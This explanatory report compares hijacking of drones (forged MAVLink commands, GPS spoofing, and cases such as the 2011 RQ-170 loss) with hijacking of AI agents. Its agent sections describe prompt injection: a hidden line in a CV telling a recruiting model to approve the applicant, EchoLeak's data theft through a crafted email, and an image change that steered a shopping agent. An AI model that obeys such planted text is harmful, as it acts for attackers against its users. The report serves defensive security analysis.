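# Securing the command channel of autonomous AI agents: lessons from drone spoofing and control-link attacks

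## How drones and AI agents receive instructions, and how they are hijacked

A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board. An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools, such as email, a browser, a command shell or a drone's flight interface. Both carry out instructions from people who are somewhere else. An attacker can hijack either one, often without touching it, by giving it false instructions or false information about its surroundings that make it do something its owner never intended.

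The command channel is every path by which an instruction can reach a machine and change what it does. Drone engineers have had longer to think about securing this channel than developers of AI agents have. Lorenz Meier released MAVLink, a message format that many drones use, in 2009, and its second version added a way to check who had sent a command in 2017. Prompt injection, the characteristic attack on language models, was named only in September 2022. How much of the drone experience applies to AI agents depends first on how each machine receives instructions.

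### A drone command, from the operator's screen to the autopilot

To send a small drone to the far side of a field, an operator clicks the spot on a map at her ground station, the computer or handset she uses to command the drone. The ground station turns the click into a message and sends it over the control link, the radio or network connection that carries commands to the drone and status reports back. The drone's autopilot, a small computer running flight software, reads the message and drives the motors to fly there.

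*Micro Air Vehicle Link (MAVLink) in a Nutshell* (Koubâa, Allouch and colleagues, 2019) describes the format that the open-source autopilots ArduPilot and PX4 both use for such messages. Each message has a header with the sender's identity, a sequence number and the message type. The data come next, followed by a checksum, a number computed from the rest of the message that lets the receiver detect damage in transit. Computing the checksum requires no secret, so an attacker can also produce a correct one.

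MAVLink's *Command Protocol* defines a command as an identifier with up to seven numerical parameters. Takeoff needs an altitude, while landing needs no parameters. A destination needs coordinates, a height and a field that specifies what the height is measured from. Riyadh, for example, lies some 600 metres above sea level, so if an operator there meant 10 metres above the ground but the drone interpreted the height as 10 metres above the sea, it could fly into the ground. The drone acknowledges each command as accepted, in progress, or rejected with a reason code. "Accepted" means only that the command is valid and that the flight software will attempt it. If the ground station receives no acknowledgement, it sends the command again.

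The link carries traffic even when the operator does nothing. ArduPilot's *MAVLink Basics* describes a "heartbeat" message that each device sends once a second. If the drone stops receiving messages, it follows the lost-link procedure its owner has configured, such as hovering, returning or landing.

Much of what steers a drone is not sent over the control link during flight. A stored mission, for example, is a command given in advance. PX4's *Mission Mode (Multicopter)* describes a flight plan that the operator usually uploads before launch and the drone then flies autonomously. PX4 checks the plan first and will not start one that conflicts with a geofence, a boundary that the flight software prevents the drone from crossing.

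The other influence is the drone's estimate of its position. Motion sensors alone can maintain that estimate for only a few seconds before the errors grow too large, according to ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning*. The autopilot therefore combines them with satellite positioning (GPS), a compass, a barometer and sometimes other instruments. Each time a satellite position arrives, the software compares it with its prediction and uses the difference to correct the estimate. Most small drones depend on GPS alone for following waypoints, respecting geofences and returning home, and civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, according to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026).

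A satellite navigation signal contains no commands, so it is not strictly part of the command channel, but it can still change where a drone flies. If a drone is hovering over a fixed point and its receiver indicates a drift to the east, the autopilot will fly west, whether or not the drift is real.

### An agent's task, from a request to an effect in the world

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, uses the example of a system that scores job applicants' CVs against a list of requirements. The example agent in this section is a recruiting assistant that does the same scoring but can also open a mailbox and send interview invitations.

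The developer has written standing instructions that cover what the assistant is for, how to score candidates and when to invite them to interview. A recruiter types a request to deal with the morning's applications. Software places both texts in the model's context window, the single sequence of text that the model reads, along with descriptions of the available tools. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request that software outside the model carries out. In this case, the request is to fetch the first CV. The software adds the CV's text to the same window. The model reads the whole sequence again, including the CV, and produces its next step, which may be a second tool call with a candidate's address and the wording of an invitation. The mail software then sends the invitation to the candidate, who has never dealt with the model.

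Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, lists what such a window holds in a working product: developer instructions, the conversation so far, tool descriptions, the output of every call, and any web pages, emails, documents or reviews the system has retrieved. Developers do not intend all of this to carry equal weight. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* sets out a "chain of command" in which instructions from OpenAI, developers and users each have a level of authority, and the model should follow the higher level when two conflict. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes a rule from the first edition that the model must treat instructions inside attachments and tool outputs as information. Under this rule the CV has no authority, but the model has to apply the ranking itself while reading the text being ranked.

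Agents can also work from instructions given in advance, as a drone does when it flies a stored mission. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents, each with its own computer and access to the apps a user chooses to connect. The user sets goals and decides what the agent may do by itself. Like the drone, the agent may act long after it is instructed, possibly with nobody watching.

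### Fixed-format commands and ordinary language

The main structural difference between a drone and an AI agent is the form of their commands. PX4 accepts about forty kinds of item in a stored mission, and Koubâa and colleagues counted around sixty types of command in MAVLink in 2019. The list has changed since, but drone commands still come from a defined list. Position reports and commands are different kinds of message, so a false position report cannot become a command to land unless the software has a fault. An agent has no such list and takes instructions in ordinary language, in any wording, within the same text as the material it is working on.

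Early telephone networks had a version of this problem. They carried control signals on the same line as the voice, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recounts how the phone companies ended this in the 1980s by moving control signals to a separate channel. SQL injection is a similar problem in databases. An attacker types a database command into a form that should hold a name or an address, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command and the form's contents separately, so that the database never treats the contents as a command.

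Language models have no equivalent point at which to separate instructions from data. David C explains that a model does not hold "data" and "instructions" internally, only a sequence of text from which it predicts the next piece. Developers can mark the CV as data and train the model to give such text less weight, but they are adding a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

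An attacker can hijack an AI agent through prompt injection, in which the model follows text as an instruction when it should only process it as content. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in his CV instructing the model to approve him, and get an interview as a result. This is indirect prompt injection, because the agent retrieves the content containing the instruction and the attacker never needs access to the agent. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instruction to the model himself.

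A drone's fixed command format limits what an attacker can order, but it does nothing to establish who sent the order. A forged command to land is as well formed as a real one, and the autopilot will acknowledge it just as promptly.

Developers cannot simply copy the drone's fixed command format, because much of an agent's usefulness comes from accepting loose instructions. An autopilot should reject a position given in a frame of reference it does not support, but an agent has to fill in what its user left out. OpenAI's chain of command includes guidance for doing so. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, goes further and asks models to look past the specific instructions to the intentions behind them. A recruiting assistant that understood only forty commands would be no more flexible than a web form. An agent's tool calls do have a fixed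 format, and software can inspect them, but a call that sends an invitation looks much the same whether the recruiter or the CV prompted it.

### Interfering with messages, and checking them

Jamming means overwhelming a signal with noise so that the receiver loses it. For example, interference near a drone can block the operator's commands, causing the drone to begin its lost-link procedure. Jamming alone does not give the attacker control, but it can make the drone behave in a way the attacker can predict.

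Spoofing means sending a counterfeit signal or message that the receiver takes for a real one. An attacker can spoof a drone by imitating navigation satellites so that it computes the wrong position, or spoof an AI agent by putting a manager's name on an email the agent will read. Replay is subtler because the message is real. For example, an attacker might record a command to land and send it again the next day.

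The receiver needs authentication to guard against counterfeit messages. This means checking that a message comes from its claimed sender and has not been altered. A user authenticates herself to an agent's service when she logs in with a password. Drones mostly need to authenticate each message separately. MAVLink 2 offers message signing for this purpose. The sender attaches a code computed with a secret key, and the receiver uses the code to authenticate the message.

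MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* specifies how. The ground station and the autopilot both hold the same 32-byte key. The sender joins the key, the message and a timestamp, runs them through a standard scrambling function (SHA-256), and attaches the first 48 bits of the result:

signature = first 48 bits of SHA-256(key + message + timestamp)

The receiver repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and discards the message if the results differ. Someone without the key who guesses the code for a given message at random has one chance in 2^48, or about 281 trillion, of being right. To block replayed messages, the receiver also checks the timestamp and discards any message that is older than the last one on the same stream or more than a minute behind its own clock. A command to land recorded yesterday therefore fails even though its signature is genuine.

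An eavesdropper can still read every signed message, because signing does not encrypt it. Signing is also optional, and PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* lists "disabled" as the default setting. With signing disabled, the autopilot accepts all messages regardless of their signature.

### Three routes to a hijack

An attacker can forge a command to a drone by sending a message over the control link that the autopilot mistakes for the operator's, or by altering a real message in transit. Sharifi and colleagues cite a demonstration in which Rodday and others injected control commands into a drone through a poorly protected Wi-Fi link. For an AI agent, the forged command is a prompt injection. Rijo's example from industry is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot catalogued in 2025, which let an attacker extract private data with one crafted email, without the user clicking on anything.

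An attacker can also falsify what the machine observes without changing its commands. Yu, Kolotylo and colleagues (2025), in *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics*, distinguish attacks on the link between drone and command centre from attacks on how the drone functions, and they class GPS spoofing as the latter. A spoofed drone still obeys its real operator but relies on a false position, which lets an attacker divert or steal it. Similarly, a shopping assistant can follow its user's instructions and still buy the wrong product because a seller's listing contains a false specification.

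Forged commands and false observations reach a drone through separate equipment, the command radio and the satellite receiver. Both reach an AI agent through its context window, where they can be hard to tell apart. Rijo reports a test from StakeBench, a 2026 benchmark for web agents, in which researchers changed only a product's picture and left its text, ratings and page layout as they were. The agent then chose that product in 76.67% of trials, up from 10%. The result alone does not show whether the picture misinformed the model or instructed it. As a working rule, this report treats planted content as a forged command if the model obeys it, and as a false observation if the model merely believes it.

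The remaining route is to take over the real commander's station or account. Koubâa and colleagues want drones to authenticate ground stations so that they don't accept commands from a "hacked/fake" one. Signing exposes a fake station because it lacks the key, but a hacked station has the key, so its commands carry valid signatures. Likewise, an intruder who logs in to an agent's service with a stolen password gives instructions with the user's full authority. The agent is working correctly when it follows them, and checking where they came from will reveal nothing wrong.

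### Families of defence

Yu and colleagues sort the protections for drones into prevention, detection and mitigation. A slightly narrower grouping, authentication and detection, suits a comparison with agents. Authentication means establishing who sent an instruction before the machine acts on it. Detection means checking for signs that a hijack is already under way, such as a satellite position that disagrees with the motion sensors or repeated failed tool calls in an agent's log.

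Limits and fail-safes restrict the damage when a false instruction or observation gets through. A geofence is a limit for drones. The classic limit for software is a reference monitor, a program outside the controlled component that checks every action before it takes effect and cannot be bypassed. A fail-safe determines what the machine does when its commands stop or become doubtful. A drone follows its lost-link procedure, and an agent might stop and wait for its user.

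## Forged commands on drone control links

If a drone does not check who is sending its commands, anyone who can transmit to it may be able to fly it. Researchers demonstrated this on consumer and police drones between 2013 and 2016. In March 2026 the US government's cybersecurity agency warned that PX4 autopilots still accept unauthenticated commands unless their owners switch on message signing. Signing prevents outsiders from forging most commands, but many operators don't use it because it is inconvenient. It fails if the attacker has the key or controls the ground station.

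### Early demonstrations on consumer and police drones

In December 2013 the security researcher Samy Kamkar told the trade publication eWeek that he could take over a small drone in flight and use it for his own purposes (Rash, 2013, *Security Researcher Demonstrates It's Easy to Hijack Airborne Drones*). He considered such a theft cheap and easy, especially if the drone's designers had neglected security. He also described limits to the method and precautions that owners could take.

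Nils Rodday, then a master's student at the University of Twente, attacked a more expensive drone. According to EIT's *EIT Digital Master student becomes worldwide expert on drone security*, a manufacturer lent him a professional model of the kind that police forces and fire departments fly, and he took over its steering. This is the Wi-Fi demonstration that Sharifi and colleagues cite. Rodday presented the result at the RSA security conference in San Francisco in 2016. Engadget's *Even expensive police drones are easy to hijack, hacker says* (2016) put the takeover's range at up to a mile.

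The drone's radio chips could encrypt its commands. Help Net Security's *Researcher demonstrates hijacking of police drone* explains that this encryption was off because it delayed the drone's response to the controls, and customers would not pay for a less responsive machine. The manufacturer also could not update the drones it had already sold. Rodday tested only one model, but he reasonably expected other drones to have the same weakness because their makers used similar technology.

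In June 2016 a team at Johns Hopkins University reported three ways to make a hobby drone land or crash by sending it rogue commands in flight. Unmanned Aerial Online's *Johns Hopkins Researchers Exploit Vulnerabilities of Consumer Drones* (2016) identifies the model in the university's video as a Parrot Bebop. The team had sent its findings to the drone's maker early that year but had received no response by the end of May, according to *Team makes hobby drones crash to expose design flaws* (2016). Lanier Watkins, who supervised the work, wanted manufacturers to build security in at the factory, because an update might come too late.

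These demonstrations by researchers show that a takeover was possible, but not how often anyone attempted one for gain. They are also a decade old, and some manufacturers have since improved their links. Shelby (2026) reports in *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* that DJI drones encrypt traffic on the control link with a new key each time they power on. Recent DJI models for businesses can also authenticate both ends of the link. But DJI does not publish the design, so outsiders have difficulty checking it. Shelby cites Schiller and others, who found that DJI drones broadcast their own position and their operator's without encryption, although the company had claimed otherwise.

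### The 2026 warning about PX4

The first version of MAVLink had no authentication, and signing in version 2 is optional. If a PX4 operator leaves signing off, anyone with access to the MAVLink connection can send the autopilot any message without proving who they are, according to *ICSA-26-090-02*, an advisory that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published on 31 March 2026. Dolev Aviv of Cyviation reported the problem, catalogued as CVE-2026-1579.

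One of those messages opens a shell, a text interface for running programs directly on the flight computer. MAVLink's fixed list of commands normally limits what a forger can order, but the shell gives access to much that is not on the list. PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments* warns that an attacker on an unsecured link can also delete files, replace the stored mission, switch off the motors or end the flight in a deliberate crash. None of these requires the shell, and all are ordinary functions that ground stations use.

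MITRE's *PX4 Autopilot Missing authentication for critical function* (2026) rates the weakness "critical", with scores of 9.8 out of 10 on version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System and 9.3 on version 4.0. The scores are high because the attack is simple, works over a network, and needs neither an account nor a mistake by the victim. They do not measure how many drones an attacker can reach. An attacker has to be nearby to reach a drone on a short-range radio, but anyone can reach a drone whose MAVLink connection is open to the internet. CISA therefore advises operators to keep such connections off the internet and behind firewalls.

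CISA knew of no public exploitation when it issued the advisory. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026), a commercial tracking page, still listed no evidence of any as of 30 October. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because the owner of a crashed drone may be unable to tell a forged command from a fault. Without signatures, an attacker's messages look like the operator's.

It is debatable whether CVE-2026-1579 is a flaw in PX4. A drone running PX4 accepts commands from strangers unless its manufacturer secures the link. PX4 describes this open default as intentional, for development and testing, and says the companies that build PX4 into their products are responsible for securing it. PX4 cannot ship with signing already working, because its code is public and any key included with it would be public too. But PX4 could make the autopilot refuse to fly until the owner had either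 set a key or explicitly declined one.

MITRE's record lists only one affected version, a simulator build of PX4 1.16.0, but any PX4 autopilot without a key accepts unsigned messages. ArduPilot has the same default and runs on more than a million vehicles, according to *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (Konapalli, Ben Othmane et al., 2026). The paper cites earlier real-world tests by Marty, in which forged messages could compromise an ArduPilot drone in flight, and a study in which Kwon and others found that a remote attacker could disable a mission or force a drone to hover.

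### How MAVLink 2 signs a message

One device, often the ground station, generates the shared 32-byte key and passes it to the others over a connection outsiders cannot reach, such as a USB cable. From then on, the sender adds 13 bytes to every message: one for a link number, six for a timestamp and six for the signature.

The link number identifies the connection that carries the message. A drone may have both a Wi-Fi connection and a slower radio, and a genuine message sent by radio could arrive after a newer one sent by Wi-Fi. If the drone kept only one record of the latest timestamp, it would wrongly treat the late message as a replay. The drone therefore keeps a separate timestamp for each combination of sending system, component and link.

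The timestamp counts 10-microsecond units since the start of 2015, Greenwich Mean Time. Each message must have a higher timestamp than the previous one from the same sender on the same link, so if two messages leave within the same 10 microseconds, the sender adds one to the previous value.

The signature is the 48-bit SHA-256 code from the earlier formula, except that the full input also includes the link number. A small change to the input produces a completely different output, and there is no practical way to recover the key from the output.

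Suppose an operator orders her drone to land at noon GMT on 1 December 2026. That is 376,056,000 seconds after the start of 2015, so the timestamp, which counts in units of 10 microseconds, is 37,605,600,000,000. The drone computes a signature that matches the one in the message and finds that the timestamp is higher than the last one on that link. It accepts the command and records the new timestamp.

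Ten seconds later, an attacker without the key sends a forged command to fly somewhere else. The command is well formed, with a correct checksum and a timestamp 1,000,000 units later than the operator's, but he has to guess the six-byte signature because he cannot compute it without the key. The drone calculates a different signature and discards the message. It also ignores the forged timestamp, because MAVLink forbids a receiver to update its timestamp record from an incorrectly signed message. Without this rule, an attacker could forge a timestamp far in the future and make the drone reject its real operator's commands.

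The attacker then tries a replay. He has recorded the operator's genuine command to land, and he resends it 30 seconds after noon. Its signature is correct, but the ground station has been sending heartbeats every second, so the latest timestamp the drone has stored is now around 37,605,603,000,000. The recording is about 3,000,000 units too old, and the drone discards it. If the attacker updates the timestamp, he changes the input to SHA-256 and the old signature no longer matches.

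The attacker's remaining option is to keep guessing signatures. With one chance in 2^48 per guess, he would need about 8,900 years on average at 1,000 guesses a second, or about half that if he could try the possible signatures for a single message without repeating any. A rate of 1,000 guesses a second is a high estimate for the slow radios that many MAVLink drones use, which Shelby puts at 19.2 to 250 kilobits a second. In a test that a developer describes in the forum thread *Post-quantum authentication for MAVLink C2*, a typical command took up 41 bytes, or 54 with a MAVLink signature, so the fastest of those radios could carry fewer than 600 such messages a second.

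The timestamp check is less robust than the signature. In *Timestamp Manipulation-Based GPS Spoofing Attacks on the MAVLink 2.0 Protocol*, Colton, Oracevic and Dilek (2025) found that an attacker can undermine the timestamp check when the drone sets its clock by satellite.

### Why operators leave signing off

The simplest reason is that signing is off by default. According to PX4's latest documentation, signing has no separate switch and starts only when the owner gives the autopilot a key. PX4 was also slow to support signing. In an undated forum thread, *Message Signing In PX4*, John asked whether the project intended to add it, because one proposal had been waiting since 2021. A respondent suggested encrypting the connection instead.

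That was reasonable advice, because an encrypted radio or a virtual private network can authenticate everything on the link and, unlike signing, also hide it from eavesdroppers. PX4's hardening guide treats signing as optional for operators who have such a link. According to the guide, experts audited the signing protocol when it was drafted, but nobody has audited PX4's implementation. An operator with signing off may still be well protected, although encryption varies in quality. Shelby notes that one common type of MAVLink radio offers encryption with a single unchanging key shared by every radio in the network.

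Keys also take work to manage. The ground station, the autopilot and any camera or onboard computer that exchanges messages with them must all hold the same key. PX4 does not change keys automatically, and it does not allow key changes while the drone is armed (its motors are ready to run). If the owner loses the key, no command sent over the link can restore access, because an attacker could use it too. Someone has to retrieve the drone and delete the key from its memory card, or reinstall its software through a debugging port. A small operator who has never been attacked may think a lockout is more likely than an attack.

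Older or simpler equipment also makes signing harder to use. MAVLink software that does not support signing has to discard signed messages, so one outdated component can stop a system from working. Some devices cannot sign messages, including many receivers that warn of nearby aircraft. Even with signing on, PX4 accepts a few types of unsigned message, including the heartbeat and reports on the state of the radio link, so an attacker can still forge these. PX4 accepts unsigned traffic warnings only on a connection that the owner has set aside for a traffic receiver, since otherwise anyone on the link could make the drone avoid nonexistent aircraft.

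Signing a MAVLink message adds 13 bytes, which lengthens a 41-byte command by about a third and is tolerable on most links. But the short signature depends on a shared key, so any device that has the key can sign as any other. According to PX4, a valid signature proves only that the sender has the key. A camera with the key could send flight commands as though it were the ground station.

Public-key signatures would solve this. The operator would sign commands with a private key that only she held, and the drone would check the signatures with a matching public key that need not be secret. But the signatures are long. The developer who started the thread on post-quantum authentication proposed a 4,627-byte signature designed to withstand quantum computers. At 19.2 kilobits a second, it would take almost two seconds to send. When another participant called adding one to every message "untenable",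 the developer replied that he meant them only for critical commands such as changes of destination. Even a conventional public-key signature took 72 bytes in his tests, nearly tripling the size of the command.

He also found that a widely used relay program, which passes messages between ground stations and drones, removed any signature attached to the end of a message. It gave no warning, and the drone received a valid but unsigned command. He solved this by sending the signature as a separate MAVLink message, which the relay would pass on intact. A new form of authentication has to pass intact through every piece of software between the operator and the drone, including programs that were not written to support it.

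Processing load is probably a smaller obstacle than it was. Rodday's police drone had encryption turned off because of the delay it caused, and Colton and colleagues still list limited computing power among the reasons for weak drone security. But on a modern server chip, the developer in the thread needed only about a microsecond to compute a shared-key code for each message. He had not yet repeated the measurement on hardware closer to a flight computer. That hardware would be slower, but probably not by enough to matter to an operator sending a few commands a minute.

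### Jamming, stolen keys and compromised ground stations

Signing commands does not protect a drone against jamming. An attacker needs no key to jam the link, and jamming blocks correctly signed commands along with everything else. The drone then follows its lost-link procedure, whether or not signing is on.

Signing also fails if the attacker obtains the key. PX4 stores it in a file on the drone's memory card, where anyone with the card can read it. A lost or captured drone can therefore expose every other drone that uses the same key. Logs are another risk, so MAVLink's guidance for developers is to remove the key from them and strip signatures from recorded messages. If an operator discovers during a flight that the key has been stolen, she cannot replace it until the drone is on the ground and disarmed. This restriction also stops a thief from changing the key in mid-air and locking her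 out.

A compromised ground station already has the key, so signing does not help there either. The best-known case of malware near a drone ground station occurred in 2011 at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where American pilots remotely flew Predator and Reaper drones over Afghanistan and Iraq. On 7 October, Wired magazine reported that a virus was recording pilots' keystrokes and had resisted attempts to remove it. *Computer virus hits military drone program* (2011), an Associated Press story published by MPR News, added that, according to Wired, the virus had not stopped any missions and no theft of classified data had been confirmed.

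The Air Force disputed much of this. Air Force Space Command's *Malware Did Not Affect U.S. Air Force Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations* (2011), a statement of 13 October, described the malware as a common program for stealing login details, not a keystroke recorder. It had infected Windows computers on a stand-alone support network that were part of the ground control system but separate from the system pilots used to fly the aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *Air Force says drone computer virus poses ‘no threat’* (2011) quoted a spokesperson, Colonel Kathleen Cook, as saying that control of the aircraft "was never in question".

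The accounts also conflict over who found the infection. In *Get Hacked, Don't Tell*, Shachtman (2011) reported that officials at Creech knew about it for two weeks without telling the 24th Air Force, which was responsible for network defence and learned of it from the press. The Air Force said that the 24th detected the malware itself on 15 September and notified the base. Shachtman relied partly on an unnamed source, and the Air Force had an interest in playing the incident down.

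Creech is evidence of how malware can reach a system that its owners have isolated, but it is not an example of a forged command, since neither side reported that anyone had hijacked a drone. The Air Force found the malware on portable drives approved for moving data between systems, and *Treating a Virus* in Air & Space Forces Magazine reported General Robert Kehler's explanation that it had probably entered when someone changed a hard drive. According to the Air Force, the separation between support computers and flight controls protected the aircraft. If the malware had reached the flight controls and started issuing commands, message signing would not have stopped it.

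### Replacing the radio with a cable

Another way to keep attackers from reaching the control link is to replace the radio with optical fibre. Fibre-optic drones carry a spool of glass fibre, about as thin as a human hair, that unwinds behind them as they fly. The fibre carries commands to the drone and video back. *Fiber Optic Drones* (Braszko, 2025), a US Army publication, describes the risk of interception as almost nonexistent. Radio jamming has no effect on the link, and an attacker would need physical access to the fibre to interfere with the commands.

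Russia began using fibre-optic drones against Ukraine in 2023, and Ukraine soon adopted them too. Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026) reported in September that fibre-optic models made up 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. The technology has also spread to other conflicts. RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) covers its adoption by Hezbollah and mentions cables as long as 50 kilometres.

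The cable has drawbacks that signing does not. Its spool adds weight and bulk, so the drone can carry less else. The drone gets harder to steer as the trailing fibre gets longer, and pilots need special training. The fibre can break if the drone circles an object or catches the line in its own propeller, and the operator then loses both control and video. Operators can't wind the fibre back in, so it litters the ground. Several cables glinting in the light and leading back to the same place can also reveal the operators' position.

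Fibre has become expensive, partly because AI data centres compete for the supply. In 404 Media's *War and Data Centers Are Driving Up the Cost of Fiber-Optic Cable* (2026), a Ukrainian soldier recalled paying $300 for a 50-kilometre spool that cost $2,500 by May. He thought fibre was becoming less common at the front as a result. This is hard to reconcile with the National Guard's figures, although he may have been describing different military units. Prices continued to rise, and in November a Ukrainian drone maker reported a tenfold increase, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center buildout triggers massive fiber optic cable shortage*. UNN's *Russia is actively purchasing Chinese fiber optic cable* (2026), a summary of Financial Times reporting, put the price at almost $30 a kilometre.

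These drawbacks can be acceptable for a military drone on a one-way flight. A trailing cable would be much less practical for a drone that inspects farmland or delivers parcels, so civilian operators will mostly have to secure their radio links. Developers of AI agents have even less scope for this kind of isolation, because an agent that handles email, unlike a drone, has to read messages from strangers.

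A cable also delivers commands without authenticating them, so an intruder who takes over the ground station can send commands to the drone. If the drone navigates by satellite, it still receives those signals through the air, where an attacker can counterfeit them.

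## False satellite signals and diverted drones

An attacker who transmits counterfeit satellite signals can give a drone a false position and divert it without forging any commands. The autopilot still follows its operator's real commands, but it navigates using the false position. A University of Texas team showed in 2012 that this works on a small civilian helicopter drone. Iran's claim to have captured an American spy drone the same way in 2011 remains unproven. In 2026 Ukrainian strike drones repeatedly strayed into the Baltic states, and Ukraine and Lithuania blame Russian spoofing.

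### How a receiver computes its position

A navigation satellite broadcasts its position and the time each signal leaves. The signal travels at the speed of light, so a receiver can use the arrival time to calculate its distance from the satellite. That distance is more than 20,000 kilometres, according to *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Threats in UAV Navigation* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), so the signal takes about 67 milliseconds to arrive. An error of one microsecond in the arrival time changes the calculated distance by 300 metres.

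One distance places the receiver somewhere on a sphere around the satellite. Three spheres would be enough to fix its position if its clock were perfect, but satellites carry atomic clocks and a drone's receiver has a cheap one. If that clock is wrong by an amount δ, every measured distance is wrong by the same cδ, where c is the speed of light. The receiver therefore treats its clock error as a fourth unknown and uses a fourth satellite to solve for it. Khan, Mohsin and Iqbal (2021), in *On GPS spoofing of aerial platforms*, give one equation for each satellite:

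(X − xᵢ)² + (Y − yᵢ)² + (Z − zᵢ)² = (Rᵢ − cδ)²

Here X, Y and Z are the receiver's coordinates, xᵢ, yᵢ and zᵢ are those of satellite i, and Rᵢ is the measured distance, including the clock error. Four satellites give four equations, and the receiver solves them for its position and the time.

This calculation does not check where the signals came from. If a receiver accepts counterfeit signals whose arrival times match another location, it will compute that location as its own. Civilian signals follow a published format and are so weak when they reach the ground that a nearby transmitter can override them. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, told the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2012 that civilian GPS signals were like Monopoly money, with a detailed structure but no protection against forgery.

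### Real orders carried out from a false position

Suppose an operator sends her drone to a point one kilometre to the north. On the way, counterfeit signals gradually shift its computed position 200 metres to the east of where it really is. The autopilot corrects for the apparent drift by flying west. It stops when the computed position matches the destination, which leaves the real drone 200 metres west of it. In general:

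true position on arrival = ordered destination − error in the computed position

Message signing does not help, because the command is genuine and the drone obeys it. The drone then reports in a correctly signed message that it has arrived, and the operator's map shows it at the destination. In an animation that Humphreys showed to the House, a "ghost" aircraft marked the computed position and lined up with the destination while the real aircraft flew somewhere else.

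A false position also undermines a geofence, because the flight software compares the boundary with the drone's computed position. Khan and colleagues point out that spoofing can take a drone into a no-fly zone this way.

The attacks a drone is vulnerable to depend on how it is flown. A pilot who steers by hand and keeps the drone in sight does not need GPS, so Khan and colleagues rate manual flight as safe from GPS attacks, though an attacker can still interfere with the control link. A drone flying a stored mission can continue without a control signal, but it relies on satellites to determine its position. Giving a drone more autonomy therefore shifts much of the risk from the commands it receives to the observations it makes.

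### The American drone that Iran captured in 2011

In early December 2011 the United States lost an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth surveillance drone operated by the CIA. Iran soon displayed the drone, largely intact, on state television.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer* contains the most detailed Iranian explanation, given by an unnamed engineer who was reportedly working on the captured aircraft. He said that Iranian specialists jammed the drone's communications, which forced it onto autopilot, and then falsified its GPS position so that it landed in Iran at what it computed to be its home base in Afghanistan. He attributed the damage to the drone's underside to a difference of a few metres in altitude between the two sites.

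This would explain how Iran obtained an almost undamaged aircraft, something US officials could not explain. Robert Densmore, a former US Navy electronic warfare specialist, told the newspaper that such manipulation was possible but not easy. But the account rests on one anonymous source, who offered no recordings or flight data to support it and whose country had strong reason to advertise its abilities.

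American officials denied that Iran had brought the drone down. In ABC News' *U.S. Continues Radio Silence on Drone Held by Iran* (2011), a Pentagon spokesman said the controllers had lost control of the drone and that there was no indication of hostile activity. A senior official quoted in Fox News' *Iran Hijacked Spy Drone With GPS Hack?* (2015) called the hijacking claim "ludicrous". According to SecurityWeek, the Air Force said it knew the cause but did not disclose it. General Schwartz of the Air Force mentioned only an investigation into a possible combination of pilot error and technical malfunctions. The United States also had a reason to deny a hijacking, since admitting one would have exposed a weakness in its other drones.

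A drone returning to base on false coordinates would not have arrived, so the RQ-170 Sentinel's failure to return is weaker evidence of a malfunction than it seems. An analyst in The Christian Science Monitor's *US considered missions to destroy RQ-170 Sentinel drone lost in Iran* thought this failure suggested a software or mechanical fault, because the drone should have flown back to base when it lost contact.

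A better reason to doubt the Iranian claim is that military GPS signals are encrypted to prevent counterfeiting, and a drone of this kind probably had access to them. WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012) reports that Humphreys and others found the claim incredible for this reason. Owano (2011), in *RQ-170 drone's ambush facts spilled by Iranian engineer*, reported that other GPS specialists considered the technique possible but were not confident that Iran had used it. A decade later, Khan and colleagues still described the claim as unverified. Iran certainly had the drone, but the public evidence does not establish how Iran got it.

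### The Texas demonstration of 2012

The RQ-170 affair prompted Humphreys and his students to find out whether anyone could hijack a drone by spoofing GPS. The US Department of Homeland Security let them try at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, on condition that they brought their own drone.

The team chose a Hornet Mini, an $80,000 helicopter drone that police forces used. Its autopilot combined satellite positions with readings from an altimeter, a magnetometer and motion sensors, much as larger commercial drones do. In June 2012 its operator set it to hover 50 feet (15 metres) above the ground. From a hilltop about 600 metres away, the team's transmitter took over the satellite receiver and gave it a false position that drifted upwards. The autopilot was set to hold its height, so it dived to correct the apparent climb. A safety pilot took manual control about 10 feet (3 metres)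 above the ground and prevented a crash.

The drone's other sensors did not stop the dive. Its receiver had a standard check that discards any satellite signal inconsistent with the rest, but the check did not help because the counterfeit signals were all consistent with one another.

The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012) described the result as the first known unequivocal demonstration that such a takeover was feasible. That description seems fair, since the team named the aircraft, repeated the takeover several times, and worked on a government range with the department's help. The team's later journal paper, *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014), distinguishes capturing a drone, which means gaining the ability to dictate its estimates of position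 and speed, from controlling where it goes afterwards.

Controlling a drone is much harder than confusing its navigation. Humphreys told the House that an attacker who wants to steer a drone precisely has to know its true position and speed from moment to moment, which probably means tracking it by radar or laser. An attacker who only wants to confuse it doesn't need that information. At White Sands, the team controlled a drone in three dimensions, but only briefly.

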